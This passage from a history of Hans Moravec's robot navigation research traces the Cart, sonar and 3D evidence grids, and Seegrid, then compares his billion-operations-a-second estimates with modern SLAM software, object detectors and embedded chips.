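The project also ran late. IT World Canada reported that Moravec meant to have a 1,000-MIPS robot navigating by such maps by 2003. The computers arrived on time, but after two and a half years of a three-year contract he had finished about half the agenda and had not yet made an autonomous run, and he asked for another two or three years. He attributed the delay solely to "the richness of the problem". That is a fair explanation, and it means that even with adequate computers finally available, the software needed at least 50% more time than he had planned.

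In *To See the World*, Moravec (2004) described the history as a series of steps in computing power. The Cart, at 1 MIPS, became confused about every 20 metres, and the sonar maps of 1990, at 20 MIPS, failed about every 1,000 metres. He gave no distance for the three-dimensional maps of 2000, at 500 MIPS, and wrote only of their "potential for very reliable navigation". The first sonar grids had already worked well on a 1-MIPS VAX, so much of the improvement between the Cart and the 1990 maps came from the grid and the sensor rather than from faster computing.

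By the mid-1990s the best sonar robots could travel office hallways for days before getting lost, but Moravec had found that customers rejected a robot that failed after a month and tolerated one that had worked for six months. In the early 2000s many groups switched to a laser scanner from the German company Sick, which made flat maps much better. It measured distances across half a circle in quarter-degree steps, accurate to about a centimetre, and some of the robots that used it seemed to travel reliably. But the scanner cost about $5,000 and measured only a single horizontal slice, so Moravec still preferred cameras.

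### Seegrid

In February 2003 Moravec and Scott Friedman founded Seegrid in Pittsburgh to sell robots that used the three-dimensional maps. The first product was to be a cart that a customer trained by pushing it once round a building and naming the important stops. It would then drive to any stop on command, comparing what its cameras saw with the map from its training tour. In 2004 Moravec put its onboard computing at about a billion operations a second, equal to a guppy's brainpower on the scale he had derived from the retina. Six months later he gave a figure of 2,000 MIPS for the vehicles planned for 2005.

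In *Research Background*, a founding statement for the company, Moravec (2003) said that cheap personal computers now had the necessary power, but that the approach "would not be feasible for many years yet" without the technical innovations of the previous decades. This was a more balanced view than the one he had taken in 1976. By his figures for the 1992 program, the innovations contributed a factor of 100, about as much as the growth in computing power from 1 MIPS to 100 MIPS.

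Seegrid kept the method for some time. *Multidimensional Evidence Grids and System and Methods for Applying Same* (Moravec 2009), a patent application assigned to the company, covers navigation by evidence grids with an adjustable sensor model. Seegrid now sells driverless tow tractors and lift trucks for factories and warehouses, which it says navigate with lidar (laser rangefinders) and cameras, without wires or markers on the floor. In that description, Seegrid does not say how much of the evidence grid method remains in the software, or how much computing the software uses. Because lidar measures distance directly, these trucks are no longer a clean test of what a robot can do with cameras and a billion operations a second.

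Other groups provided better tests of stereo vision. Konolige, Agrawal and colleagues (2009), in *Mapping, Navigation, and Learning for Off-Road Traversal*, used it as the main sensor on a small robot that drove across rough country. They could typically expect the robot to reach a destination several hundred metres away, whereas the Cart was never that reliable over 20 metres of indoor floor.

### The billion operations today

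In 1998 Moravec said that 1,000 MIPS, a billion operations a second, would be enough for a coarse three-dimensional awareness of space. In 2003 he said it would be enough to guide utility robots reliably through unfamiliar buildings. He estimated that recognising objects in clutter would take 10,000 MIPS.

Locating a robot by camera now needs roughly the smaller amount. ORB-SLAM3, a free program that researchers at the University of Zaragoza published in 2021 and still a standard comparison, tracks a camera's position and builds a map as it moves. It handles 30 to 40 pictures a second on a four-core 3.6 GHz desktop processor, without a graphics chip. That allows about 100 million clock cycles per picture on each core. Even if tracking kept two cores busy and each executed two instructions per cycle, one picture would need about 400 million instructions, so a computer executing a billion instructions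 a second could process two or three pictures a second. This estimate excludes most of the work of refining the map, which the program does on other cores.

ORB-SLAM3 builds a sparse map of distinctive points, as the Cart did, but its map has thousands of them and the program keeps correcting their positions. The map works well for locating the robot but poorly for finding a clear path. A dense map takes more computation, and Moravec's own programs are a fair guide to how much. At 1,000 MIPS, his 1996 version could have processed two to five pairs of pictures a second, with many gaps in the map. The far better 2002 version took 11 seconds for each view.

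Recognising objects takes more than a billion operations a second at any useful rate. YOLOv12, a neural network published in 2025, draws boxes around 80 kinds of everyday object, such as people, chairs and cups. Its smallest version needs about 6.5 billion operations for one picture of 640 by 640 pixels. At one picture a second, it would just fit within the 10,000 MIPS (10 billion instructions a second) that Moravec allowed for finding objects in clutter. At ten pictures a second, it would need 65 billion operations a second. Moravec's examples were programs that took about an hour at 10 MIPS, which is about 36 billion instructions. Those programs found the objects' positions in space, which YOLOv12's boxes do not give.

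The smallest YOLOv12 network performs about 16,000 operations per pixel. This falls between Moravec's retina estimate of 100 instructions for each detection and his 1976 estimate for the whole of human vision, which comes to at least 100,000 instructions per pixel. The network misses many objects that a person would notice.

Few robot builders now try to stay within Moravec's estimates of the computing power they need. Many use Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, a computer about the size of a bank card, which Nvidia rates at up to 67 trillion low-precision operations a second, or 67,000 times Moravec's figure for a guppy. Real programs seldom reach such peak ratings, but a robot with this chip still has far more computing power than Moravec thought a reliable delivery cart would need. Builders use much of it for recognition, which his carts were supposed to manage largely without.
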